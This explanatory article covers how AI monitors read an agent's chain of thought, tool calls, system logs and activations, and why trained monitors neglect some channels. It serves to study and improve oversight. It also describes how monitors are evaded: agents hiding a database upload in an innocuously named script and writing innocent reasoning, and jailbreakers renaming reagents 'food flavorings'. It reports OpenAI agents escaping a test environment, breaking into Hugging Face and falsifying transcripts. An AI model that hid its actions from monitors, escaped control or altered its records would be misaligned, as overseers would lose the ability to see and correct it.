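# When AI monitors ignore some of the evidence they are given

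## What monitors read, and three ways an extra channel can add nothing

An AI monitor is a model or program that reads evidence about an AI system's behaviour and returns a score or verdict on whether something is wrong. Developers use monitors especially on agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing the web with little human supervision. According to the *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Some monitors block actions before they run, while others read finished sessions and pass suspicious ones to a person.

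An agent leaves behind several kinds of evidence, and each kind is a channel (machine-learning papers say "modality"). An extra channel gives a monitor more information but can still add nothing to what it catches, for at least three reasons. A developer who mistakes one reason for another will fix the wrong thing.

### One coding agent, four channels

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing nightly backup script. In most runs the agent only repairs the script, but in a few it also copies the customer database to a server outside the company. The company records four channels from every run: the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls, the system log and the agent's activations.

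The chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before or between its actions. A plan to copy the database may appear there in plain words before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends further research into monitoring this text for intent to misbehave, and investment in such monitoring alongside existing safety methods. It acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

 

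OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared the channels directly with a suite of 13 evaluations and found that monitors reading the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors reading only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. But the watched model writes the chain of thought and can leave its plan out. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reported research in which harmless-sounding reasoning hindered the monitor. The evidence in the chain of thought is also weakening as models improve, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

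Tool calls are the commands the agent issues. They show what it tried to do, such as an upload and its destination, but seldom why. The agent writes these too, but a command has to carry out the action, however the agent describes it. The agent can still hide an upload in a script with an innocuous name, so a monitor that reads tool calls has to work out what the script does.

The operating system writes the log, which records the processes that started, the files they opened and the addresses they contacted. It doesn't record intentions, so a legitimate upload can look much like a theft. The log is also trustworthy only if the agent lacks permission to alter it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated, and Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not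 Unreadable* that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Those were transcripts, not system logs, but the same caution applies to any record an agent can alter.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, may pick up information that never appears in the text. But it returns a score without an explanation, needs labelled examples, and can be run only by someone with access to the model's internals. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) leaves activations out of its monitors, partly because training can reshape them to evade a probe. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds messages between agents as another source of evidence, which matters once several agents share a job.

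The cost of reading varies widely. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a second language model that reads every interaction can double the bill if it is as capable as the first. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, according to Hall and Thompson (2026) in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. Probes are far cheaper because the model has already computed the activations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users when the probe ran on its own graphics processor.

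### Catch rate, false positive rate and AUROC

To judge a monitor, the company needs runs that it already knows are bad or harmless. In a made-up example, it has 100 bad runs and 1,000 harmless ones, and the monitor gives each a high, middle or low score.

| Monitor's score | Bad runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 80 | 20 |
| Middle | 15 | 180 |
| Low | 5 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

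If the company flags only high scores, the catch rate is 80%, the miss rate is 20%, and the false positive rate (the share of harmless runs flagged) is 2%. Flagging middle scores as well raises the catch rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 20%. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false positive rate.

AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is the probability that a random bad run scores higher than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A bad run with a high score beats 98% of the harmless runs and ties with the other 2%, which gives 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.89 for a middle score and 0.40 for a low one. Averaging these values, weighted by the 80 high, 15 middle and 5 low bad runs, gives an AUROC of about 0.95.

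The full AUROC includes performance at thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be practical. A company with 100,000 harmless runs a month would face 20,000 false alarms at a 20% false positive rate. *Lightweight Restraints* therefore uses a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 20% and is rescaled so that a perfect monitor still scores 1.

The choice of bad cases matters at least as much. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how they were generated. A comparison between channels is therefore of little use unless every monitor is tested on the same cases.

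### Joint and separate monitors, trained and prompted

A joint monitor reads several channels together. The alternative is to give each channel its own monitor and combine the scores, for instance by averaging them or taking the highest. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* describes monitors that read only actions, only the chain of thought, or both. Tool calls count as actions, and everything else the agent writes counts as chain of thought.

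Only a monitor that reads two channels together can notice that they disagree. If the agent's reasoning mentions the company's backup server and the log shows a different address, each record may look innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that its answer looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the request. With separate classifiers for requests and answers, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. With a single classifier that read each answer together with its request, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The counts are small, and the joint classifier used a larger model to check answers, so joint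 reading may not explain the whole difference.

An advantage of separate monitors is that the designer can see and set how much each score counts. That weighting is hidden in a joint monitor, where one channel can leave another with little influence on the score without anyone having chosen it.

The other distinction is between prompted and trained monitors. A prompted monitor is a general language model with written instructions. A trained monitor, such as a probe, has parameters fitted to labelled examples. Language models can also be trained monitors. Sinha and colleagues trained open-weight models on 8,688 agent transcripts, half of them benign, to write a rationale and then a score from 0 to 10. *Lightweight Restraints* extends their work.

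Many systems combine trained and prompted monitors. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a trained probe classifies the clear cases and a prompted model reads only the uncertain ones. It made fewer errors than the prompted model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the inference cost. The distinction matters for channel neglect because a trained monitor can learn to favour one channel during its training, whereas a prompted model already has its tendencies before it is used as a monitor, so the two need different remedies.

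### Neglect, repetition and shared misses

The monitor in the earlier example, which catches 80 of 100 bad runs, might read the chain of thought and the tool calls. If the company adds the system log and the monitor still catches 80, we can't tell from that number alone why it didn't change.

The monitor may be ignoring the log, which is called channel neglect. For example, in 15 of the 20 missed runs, the agent might have hidden the upload in a script, while the log shows the database being sent to an unknown address. A monitor that reads only the log would flag all 15 runs that the joint monitor missed.

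To test for this, the company can change the log, hold the other channels fixed and see whether the monitor's score changes. It also needs the log-only monitor as a baseline to check whether the log is informative, because ignoring an uninformative channel is not a fault.

An extra channel can also add nothing because it repeats another one. Suppose the company adds the shell history, a file listing every command the agent ran. The tool calls already contain those commands, so a monitor that reads both gets no more information than one that reads only the tool calls.

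Changing the input would mislead the company here. The score might move a good deal when the shell history changes, because the monitor does use it, and the catch rate would still stay at 80. The useful measurement is how much the channel adds for a monitor that already has the others. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines such a gain for reasoning text: the performance of a monitor with the prompt and the chain of thought, minus that of a monitor with the prompt alone. It also separates an ideal monitor, with perfect knowledge of the system, from the approximate monitors people can build. An ideal monitor would never neglect a useful channel, but even an ideal monitor gains nothing from a pure copy. (A copy written by an independent program can still expose tampering, if the two versions disagree.)

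Two channels can also contain different information but mislead their monitors on the same cases. Suppose the agent sends the database to its own account at the cloud provider the company uses every day. The agent calls this a routine backup in its reasoning, and the log shows a familiar address, so both monitors pass the run.

Neither record repeats the other, and each monitor uses the channel it has. If each monitor misses 20% of bad runs and the misses are independent, the joint miss rate (the share of bad runs that both miss) is only 4%. If they miss the same runs, it is 20%. The company can't tell which is true from the monitors' separate catch rates, so it has to run both monitors on the same bad runs and count how many both miss.

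### Monitors in use in 2026

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. In March, IT Brief Australia described one such monitor at OpenAI, which read the tool use and reasoning of internal coding agents within 30 minutes of a session's end. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company's monitoring had several layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response.

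*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a prompted monitor that reads only the user's messages and the tool calls of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before an action runs. Anthropic left out the agent's prose because it might persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and the tool outputs because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Giving the monitor both made it perform worse on a small test set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The full system missed 17% of the dangerous actions in that set and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

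The monitor became the default on most individual and team plans in August. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid human testers caught 13.6%. By then, Anthropic had given the monitor more evidence about the environment, including the state of the code repository and whether outsiders can see it. The monitor's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after changes that mainly added this context.

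Probes are also in use, mostly against harmful requests from users. Google has deployed them in Gemini, and Anthropic's jailbreak defence runs a probe first and then combines a probe with a separate text classifier. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces. They trained the probe on over a million labelled passages, so the gap probably reflects training as well as the channel. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect when the agent itself cheats on a task.

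Many language-model monitors share an origin with the agents they watch. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. Monitors with a common origin may well share blind spots, even when they read different channels.

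## Why training favours one channel

A trained monitor can neglect a channel even when its training data contain everything it needs to learn from that channel. The cause is gradient descent, the usual method of training a network. A training program measures the monitor's error on labelled examples as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times, until the loss is low. The procedure doesn't reward the monitor for using all its channels, so if one channel is enough to bring the loss down, the others may hardly affect its output.

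### Gradient starvation

Suppose the company with the backup agent trains a joint monitor on 100 bad runs and 1,000 harmless ones. In every bad run, the agent's reasoning mentions copying the database, and the system log shows a transfer to an unknown address. Either channel alone would be enough to tell the bad runs from the harmless ones. But the phrase in the reasoning is easier to learn than the pattern in the log, because to use the log the monitor has to learn which addresses are normal.

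Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is log(1 + e^−m). Here m is the margin, the monitor's score in favour of the correct answer. It is zero when the monitor gives both answers equal probability and grows as the probability of the correct answer rises. The example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6.

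At first, every run contributes its full gradient to both the weights that process the reasoning and the weights that process the log. The reasoning weights improve faster, which raises the margin on all the runs. By the time the margin reaches 6, each run's gradient is a two-hundredth of its original size. The monitor would have had to learn to use the log from these same runs, so the log weights hardly change after that, an effect called gradient starvation.

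The effect would be weaker if five of the bad runs contained innocent reasoning. Their margins would stay low, so they would keep a strong influence on training. The monitor could still learn to use the log from them, unless it was large enough to memorise the five examples individually. Starvation is therefore worst when the favoured channel is enough to classify every training example correctly.

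*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. The two classes form interlocking half-moons, and a boundary that follows their shape has to use both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned this curved boundary when no straight line could separate the classes. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just pass between the classes, with a gap of 0.1. After this change, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Its training loss was close to zero and it was very confident, but its boundary ran so close to the data that a small disturbance could push a point across. Longer training didn't help, and neither did another optimiser, a different architecture or three common forms of regularisation.

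The same paper shows what can happen when the favoured cue stops working. Its networks had to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so that shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. The researchers also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A network with ordinary training scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, well below guessing. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.0% on the test, so it was possible to learn the task from shape.

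We might suspect that the colours had somehow made the shapes unusable. But when the researchers added a penalty on large outputs, which limits how confident the network can become, it reached 68.4% after training on the same coloured images. The information about shape had been there all along. (They tuned the penalty with access to the test condition, so a developer shouldn't expect a gain of that size on an unknown change.)

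Average accuracy can hide the problem. On photographs of celebrities, a network that sorted people by hair colour was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. Hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, and the network had relied on that correlation. A monitor that neglects the log could similarly score well overall if its test set contains few runs with a dangerous log and innocent reasoning.

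*Gradient Starvation* points out that starving the weaker features can protect a network from fitting their noise, as long as the favoured feature stays reliable. Counting on that reliability is risky for a monitor that favours the chain of thought, because the watched model writes that channel itself.

### How much longer the second channel takes

Gradient starvation explains why a second channel falls behind, and a theory of linear networks predicts by how much. A linear network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, but training it is more complicated than training a single layer because the weights in successive layers multiply one another. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) restates the theory for late fusion, in which each channel passes through its own layers before the network combines them.

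In the simplest case, each channel is a single number, x1 or x2, and the network has to predict a number y, such as the severity of an incident. Its prediction is a1·x1 + a2·x2. In a two-layer network, a1 and a2 are each the product of two weights, one from each layer. If all four weights start at the same small positive value ε, the two weights on each channel stay equal during training. If their shared value is u1 on the first channel and u2 on the second, then a1 = u1² and a2 = u2².

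Let s1y and s2y be the covariances of the two channels with y, s12 the covariance between the channels, and s11 and s22 their variances. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and it grows with their scale. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error then changes the weights at these rates:

rate of u1 = u1 × (s1y − a1·s11 − a2·s12)

rate of u2 = u2 × (s2y − a1·s12 − a2·s22)

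Each bracket is the covariance between a channel and the remaining error. The gradients that Fernando and colleagues derive contain the same brackets, with matrices in place of single numbers. The factor in front of the bracket causes the delay, because a tiny weight grows only by tiny amounts, however useful its channel is.

At the start, a1 and a2 are almost zero, so the brackets are approximately s1y and s2y, and both weights grow exponentially. If s1y is larger, u1 reaches a normal size at about t1 = ln(1/ε)/s1y. By that time u2 has grown only to ε^(1 − s2y/s1y), which is still small.

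Next, a1 settles at s1y/s11, the best weight for x1 on its own. This lowers the bracket for x2 to s2y − s12·s1y/s11, because x1 has already accounted for some of what x2 could have predicted. The weight on x2 has to grow the rest of the way at this slower rate, which takes a further ln(1/ε) × (1 − s2y/s1y) / (s2y − s12·s1y/s11). Adding the two times and dividing by t1 gives the ratio of the learning times:

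t2/t1 = 1 + (s1y − s2y) / (s2y − s12·s1y/s11)

The numerator is the first channel's head start, and the denominator is what the second channel can still contribute once the network has learned the first. The formula assumes that the starting weights are very small and that the denominator and both covariances with y are positive.

The table applies it to three cases. In each, y has mean 0 and variance 1, x1 = y + n1, and x2 = 0.5(y + n2), where n1 and n2 are independent noise. The errors are mean squared errors with the best possible weights.

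| Case | Variance of n1 | Variance of n2 | Error, x1 alone | Error, x2 alone | Error, both | t2/t1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equally accurate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 6 |
| x1 perfect | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | never |
| x1 less accurate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 3 |

When the channels are equally accurate, s1y is 1, s2y is 0.5, s12 is 0.5 and s11 is 1.25. The denominator is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the ratio is 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6. The network takes six times as long to learn x2 as to learn x1, even though the channels differ only in scale. If x2 were doubled, the network would learn both channels at the same time, although x2 would carry no more information than before.

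A developer can easily mistake the delay for the end of training. With starting weights of 0.001, the network learns x1 at about time 7 and x2 at about time 41, and the error stays near 0.20 for most of the interval. A developer who stops once the error levels off will keep a monitor with almost twice the error that further training would have given, and could not have predicted the second drop from the error curve up to that point.

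If x1 is perfect on the training data, the denominator becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the network never learns x2, however long the training lasts. Because x2 is redundant in those data, the network isn't yet neglecting anything by the standard of the previous section. But if x1 picks up noise with a variance of 1 after deployment, the network still gives x1 its full weight, and its squared error rises to 1, no better than always predicting the average. Using x2 alone would have given an error of 0.20. The developer may have added x2 as a backup because it duplicates x1, but that redundancy prevents the network from learning to use it.

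A monitor can learn to neglect one channel even when the other is imperfect. A network with more adjustable weights than training examples can bring its training error to zero using one channel alone, by fitting the noise in that channel as well as the signal. Its neglect of the other channel is then permanent. This is a realistic danger for monitors that read activations, since one layer of a language model can supply thousands of numbers for each token, while a company may have only a few hundred bad runs to train on.

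The network also relies on one channel for longer if it combines the channels at a deeper layer. To see why, suppose the network has learned x1, the bracket for x2 is 0.1, and every weight used only for x2 is still 0.01. Both channels share the layers after the point where they combine, and training on x1 has already brought the weights in those layers to about 1.

If the channels meet in the first layer, x2 has a single weight of its own, and the gradient on it is about 0.1. If x2 first passes through two layers of its own, the gradient on each weight is multiplied by the other weight, so it is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. With three such layers, it is 0.00001. A linear network therefore learns to use x2 without a long delay if the channels meet in the first layer, but separate encoders several layers deep make the delay much longer. The theory applies to nonlinear networks only in certain settings.

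### The first channel learned may be the less informative one

Training doesn't always favour the better channel. In the last case in the table, the network learns x1 first, even though x1 leaves an error of 0.50 and x2 leaves only 0.09. This can happen because the order depends on each channel's covariance with y, which grows with the channel's scale, while a channel's value on its own depends on its correlation with y, which scale doesn't affect. Fernando and colleagues report a toy run of this kind, in which learning the first channel lowered the loss by less than learning the second one did later. They call this "superficial modality preference", and their method counters it by training hardest on whichever channel is furthest behind.

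In nonlinear networks, the order can also depend on chance. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin et al., 2022) analyses a late-fusion network that uses two channels to sort examples into many classes. Each channel carries too little signal to identify the class in a small share of examples. A network trained on one channel alone misclassifies about that share of new examples.

For each class, the joint network learns the relevant feature from only one of the channels. Which channel it learns from depends partly on signal strength and partly on which channel's random starting weights better match its feature. Even a much weaker channel has some chance of being the one the network learns from.

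Small differences at the start matter so much because growth accelerates. In this model, the match between a channel's weights and its feature grows at a rate proportional to its current size raised to a power of at least two. Suppose two matches start at 0.011 and 0.010, and each grows at a rate equal to its square. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at about 0.1, so the 10% lead has become tenfold. By then the first channel is reducing the loss, and the second stays near its starting level for nearly all the rest of training.

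The joint network's error on new examples is close to an average of the two single-channel errors, weighted by each channel's chance of being learned. For example, if the single-channel errors are 4% and 10%, and the network learns the better channel for 70% of classes, its error will be about 5.8%, which is worse than using the better channel alone. A monitor that used both channels for every class would fail only when both lacked the signal, which would be 0.4% of cases if one channel lacking it were independent of the other lacking it.

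The training error falls to zero, so it doesn't show that the joint network is neglecting a channel. The network fits even the training examples in which the channel it relies on has too little signal, but it doesn't learn a rule that works on new examples like them. Including a handful of bad runs with innocent-looking reasoning in the training set may therefore not be enough to make a monitor learn to use the log.

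Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they classified products from images and text. The best single-channel model beat the joint model. When they tested the joint model's image encoder separately, its accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", where a model trained on images alone did better.

Their proof needs a large number of classes and a fixed final layer. A monitor often has only two classes, so the exact error formula shouldn't be applied to it. The dependence on starting weights is still a good reason to train a joint monitor several times from different random starts. Two runs with the same data and training loss might differ in whether the monitor uses the log to detect a certain kind of theft.

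### Noise that shares neurons with useful signal

A channel can also lose its influence because the network mixes that channel's noise with something useful from another channel. Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, studied networks that encode each channel separately and then combine the encodings in a fusion head. Many neurons in the fusion head respond to features from more than one channel.

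Suppose that one such neuron responds both to a suspicious phrase in the chain of thought and to routine clutter in the log. Turning the neuron down to remove the clutter would also remove the phrase. The clutter therefore stays and cancels much of the benefit of the log's useful entries. Using the log then does little to reduce the training loss, so the monitor comes to rely on the chain of thought.

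Neurons are more likely to mix features from different channels when there are more channels. Chaudhuri and colleagues derive a lower bound on the fraction of neurons that do this. If all the encoders have outputs of equal size, the bound is one half for two channels and three quarters for four. They attribute the mixing to gradient descent, which tends to confine its updates to a few directions and so packs unrelated features into the same neurons, even when the network has room to keep them apart.

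Chaudhuri and colleagues tried to correct for a neglected channel by giving it more weight, using MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records. When they multiplied the channel's weight by about four, the number of independent directions in the combined representation dropped sharply, to below that of a model trained on that channel alone. They conclude that the network was taking in mostly noisy features through neurons it already shared between channels. Giving the system log more weight in a joint monitor may likewise add more of the log's noise while adding little of its evidence.

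To fix this, they change the encoders and leave the fusion head as it is. In the simpler version, they train the ignored channel's encoder to produce representations close to those of the channel the network uses. This gives the noisy features separate dimensions, where the fusion head can filter them out.

A more direct version, explicit basis reallocation, adds a small module to each encoder, plus a second network that learns to identify which channel an encoding came from. The encoders learn to prevent that identification while keeping the final prediction accurate. A decoder then expands each encoding back to its full size.

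On the hospital records, the simpler version raised the AUROC for predicting deaths from 0.920 to 0.935, and basis reallocation raised it to 0.938. For predicting readmissions, the simpler version raised it from 0.735 to 0.740, and basis reallocation raised it to 0.760. The gain was larger when the researchers removed channels at random during testing. In that test, basis reallocation, which also filled each gap with the most similar channel available, scored 0.853 for deaths, compared with 0.824 for the model it was built on.

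Those gains are modest, and results from hospital records may not carry over to agent monitoring. A system log is valuable mainly for what the agent's reasoning leaves out, and pulling the two encodings together could erase that information. Training on the final prediction at the same time is meant to prevent this, but it protects the information only if the training set contains cases where the prediction depends on it. Two of the main theorems also assume that every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the label, which is unlikely for a monitor's channels.

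### Linear probes, deep networks and prompted models

A linear probe has one layer, so no second weight multiplies the first, and a channel's weight starts to grow without a long delay. With two equally accurate channels, a linear model would begin to learn both at once. Because the channels overlap and differ in scale, the slowest part of the fit would still take about 15 times as long as the fastest, so stopping early could leave x2 underused. Running the fit to completion avoids this problem.

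Gradient starvation applies to linear probes, and it persists even when they are fully trained. The central theorem of *Gradient Starvation* covers models that are linear in their weights and trained on cross-entropy with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), such as logistic regression probes. It shows that when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained model's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes that the features overlap only slightly. Its "features" are also patterns in the data as a whole and may combine several channels, so a developer can't conclude directly from the theorem that the log will lose influence to the activations.

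A linear probe will usually reduce a weaker channel's influence without removing it. If x2 is an exact copy of x1 at half the scale, a model can reproduce x1 with weights of 1 on x1 and 0 on x2, or with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero learns the second pair, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any solution, so the copy supplies 20% of the output. In a two-layer network with late fusion, the denominator of the learning-time formula is zero, and the copy supplies almost nothing.

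*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reviews a similar contrast for classification. In single-layer linear models and in fully connected linear networks, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the widest margin for its sum of squared weights. In diagonal networks, where each input has its own separate chain of weights, it favours solutions that use few inputs. The late-fusion network with one number per channel is a diagonal network. Depth therefore doesn't produce the neglect without separate paths.

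The learning-time formula, the competition from random starting weights and the account of shared neurons all concern networks with separate encoders. They are most relevant to a monitor that, for example, passes activations through one network and log entries through another before combining them. Such monitors are nonlinear and train on cross-entropy, so the formula is a guide to what lengthens the delay but can't be expected to predict the number of training steps.

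The case is less clear for a language model fine-tuned on labelled transcripts. The model usually reads its channels as one long text, through the same layers, and its weights are far from zero when fine-tuning begins, so the formula and the theorem on random starting weights don't apply. Gradient starvation may still occur, because an example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently contributes little to a cross-entropy gradient, whatever the architecture. If the agent's reasoning reveals every bad run in the training set, fine-tuning may therefore teach the model little about using the log.

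None of these results directly covers a prompted monitor. The developer does not fit its weights to labelled runs, so there is no monitoring loss to minimise and no covariance between a channel and the label to put into the formula. Any tendency to rely on one channel more than another comes from the model's general training, which had different examples and different goals. How a trained probe uses the system log is therefore weak evidence of how a prompted model will use it.

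Prompted models can still have strong preferences. *Tri-PvP* (2026) tested models that accept text, images and audio by giving them evidence that conflicted between these channels. Linear probes on the models' activations could detect a bias towards one kind of evidence from the early layers onward. The signal was clearest for a bias towards images and weakest for a bias towards audio. In Gemma4, the signal grew stronger up to the middle and later layers, while in Qwen2.5 it was almost at full strength within the first few. A developer who replaces the model behind a prompted monitor should therefore measure the monitor's channel preferences again.

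## Checking what each channel adds to the others

Before blaming a monitor for ignoring a channel, a developer has to find out whether that channel contains anything the others lack.

### Baselines and gains

To judge the backup agent's system log, the company needs to measure the performance of three monitors on the same test runs: one given only the log, one given every other channel, and one given all the channels, including the log. The log's single-channel baseline is the first monitor's performance. The log's gain is the third monitor's performance minus the second's.

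Comparing a channel's score with a baseline is a poor way to measure what the channel adds to that baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why with probes that predict a word's part of speech. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe given only the word does well. A probe given only activations that encoded just the exceptions would do badly, even though those activations would contain exactly the information the word lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the word and the activations together, and another on the word with zeros in place of the activations. The gain from the activations is the difference between the two probes' performance.

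Two monitors that each perform well alone may still miss the same responses, so one may add nothing to the other. The probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* separated honest from deceptive responses by a Llama model with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Apollo Research, which built them, found that the best did about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcript. That result doesn't show whether the probe catches any deceptive responses that GPT-4o misses.

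The company shouldn't measure a channel's gain with the joint monitor it suspects of neglecting that channel, because neglect would hide the gain. It can use stacking instead, as Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* to measure what activations add to a model's visible output. They trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence, so learning from one channel couldn't prevent learning from another. They then fitted a small logistic regression to the classifiers' scores, once without the activation score and once with it. The scores came from examples that the classifiers hadn't trained on, because otherwise the regression would have given the most weight to whichever classifier had memorised the most.

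### Shared, unique and synergistic information

Stacking can miss evidence that appears only when a monitor reads two channels together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) splits what two sources reveal about a third variable into shared information (found in both sources), unique information (found in only one) and synergistic information (found only in the combination).

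Suppose the reasoning either mentions an upload or doesn't, and the log either shows one or doesn't. The table gives four possible rules that determine which runs are bad. In each column, the combinations that occur are equally common.

| Reasoning mentions upload | Log shows upload | Shared | Unique to log | Synergistic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
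| No | Yes | never occurs | bad | bad | harmless |
| Yes | No | never occurs | harmless | bad | harmless |
| Yes | Yes | bad | bad | harmless | bad |

In the shared case, the agent always writes about its uploads, so either channel is enough. In the unique case, the agent's reasoning is unrelated to its actions. In the synergistic case, a run is bad when the two records disagree, meaning the agent either hid an upload or described one it never made. In the mixed case, a run is bad only if the agent planned an upload and one took place, because other programs also upload files.

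The next table shows how much information each channel gives about whether a run is bad, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| | Shared | Unique to log | Synergistic | Mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Log alone (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Gain from adding the log | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The log's baseline comes from the information it shares with the reasoning plus its own unique information. Its gain comes from that unique information plus synergistic information, which is available only when the log and the reasoning are read together. A log with a good baseline but no gain repeats the reasoning. If the baseline is at chance but the gain is large, the log helps only in combination with the reasoning, and a developer who discards every channel with an AUROC of 0.5 would lose essential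 evidence.

Averaging the scores wouldn't help in that case, because each score is no better than chance. A linear probe on the two facts would also fail, since no weighted sum separates agreement from disagreement. So the company should measure the gain twice, once by stacking and once with a monitor that reads both channels and can compare them.

Most real channels carry more than one kind of information. For the mixed case, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, report 0.31 bits of shared and 0.5 bits of synergistic information. They compute this split exactly for channels with up to about 100 possible values each, and train a neural network to approximate it for larger inputs.

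Researchers don't agree on how to define the parts, as *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) points out. Suppose a monitor has to name one of four equally common types of incident. It can learn from the log only whether data left the company, and from the reasoning only whether the agent intended harm. The two facts are independent, and together they identify the type. Williams and Beer's formula gives one bit of shared information, while the definition Liang and colleagues use gives none. The baseline and the gain are the same under both definitions, so an audit can rely on those two numbers without settling the dispute.

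### Activations computed from text

Activations are a difficult case because the model computes them from text, so strictly they contain no information beyond what is in the text and the model's weights. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version but is far less useful to a reader without the key. Activations can similarly make a property easier for a small classifier to find. They can also reveal facts about the weights, such as a goal trained into the model, which a text monitor cannot look up.

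Li and colleagues measured the gain on two tasks. In one, a model had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, and the classifiers looked for invented ones. In the other, the model answered multiple-choice questions, and the classifiers looked for wrong answers. The output side included the prompt, the response, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. The last column, calculated from their results, is the gain divided by the gap between the output-side AUROC and a perfect score.

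| Model and task | Output side | Activations alone | Both | Gain | Share of distance to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

The activations alone did better on the identifiers than on the other task, but they added less there because the output side was already close to perfect. The gains on the two tasks are similar relative to the room left for improvement.

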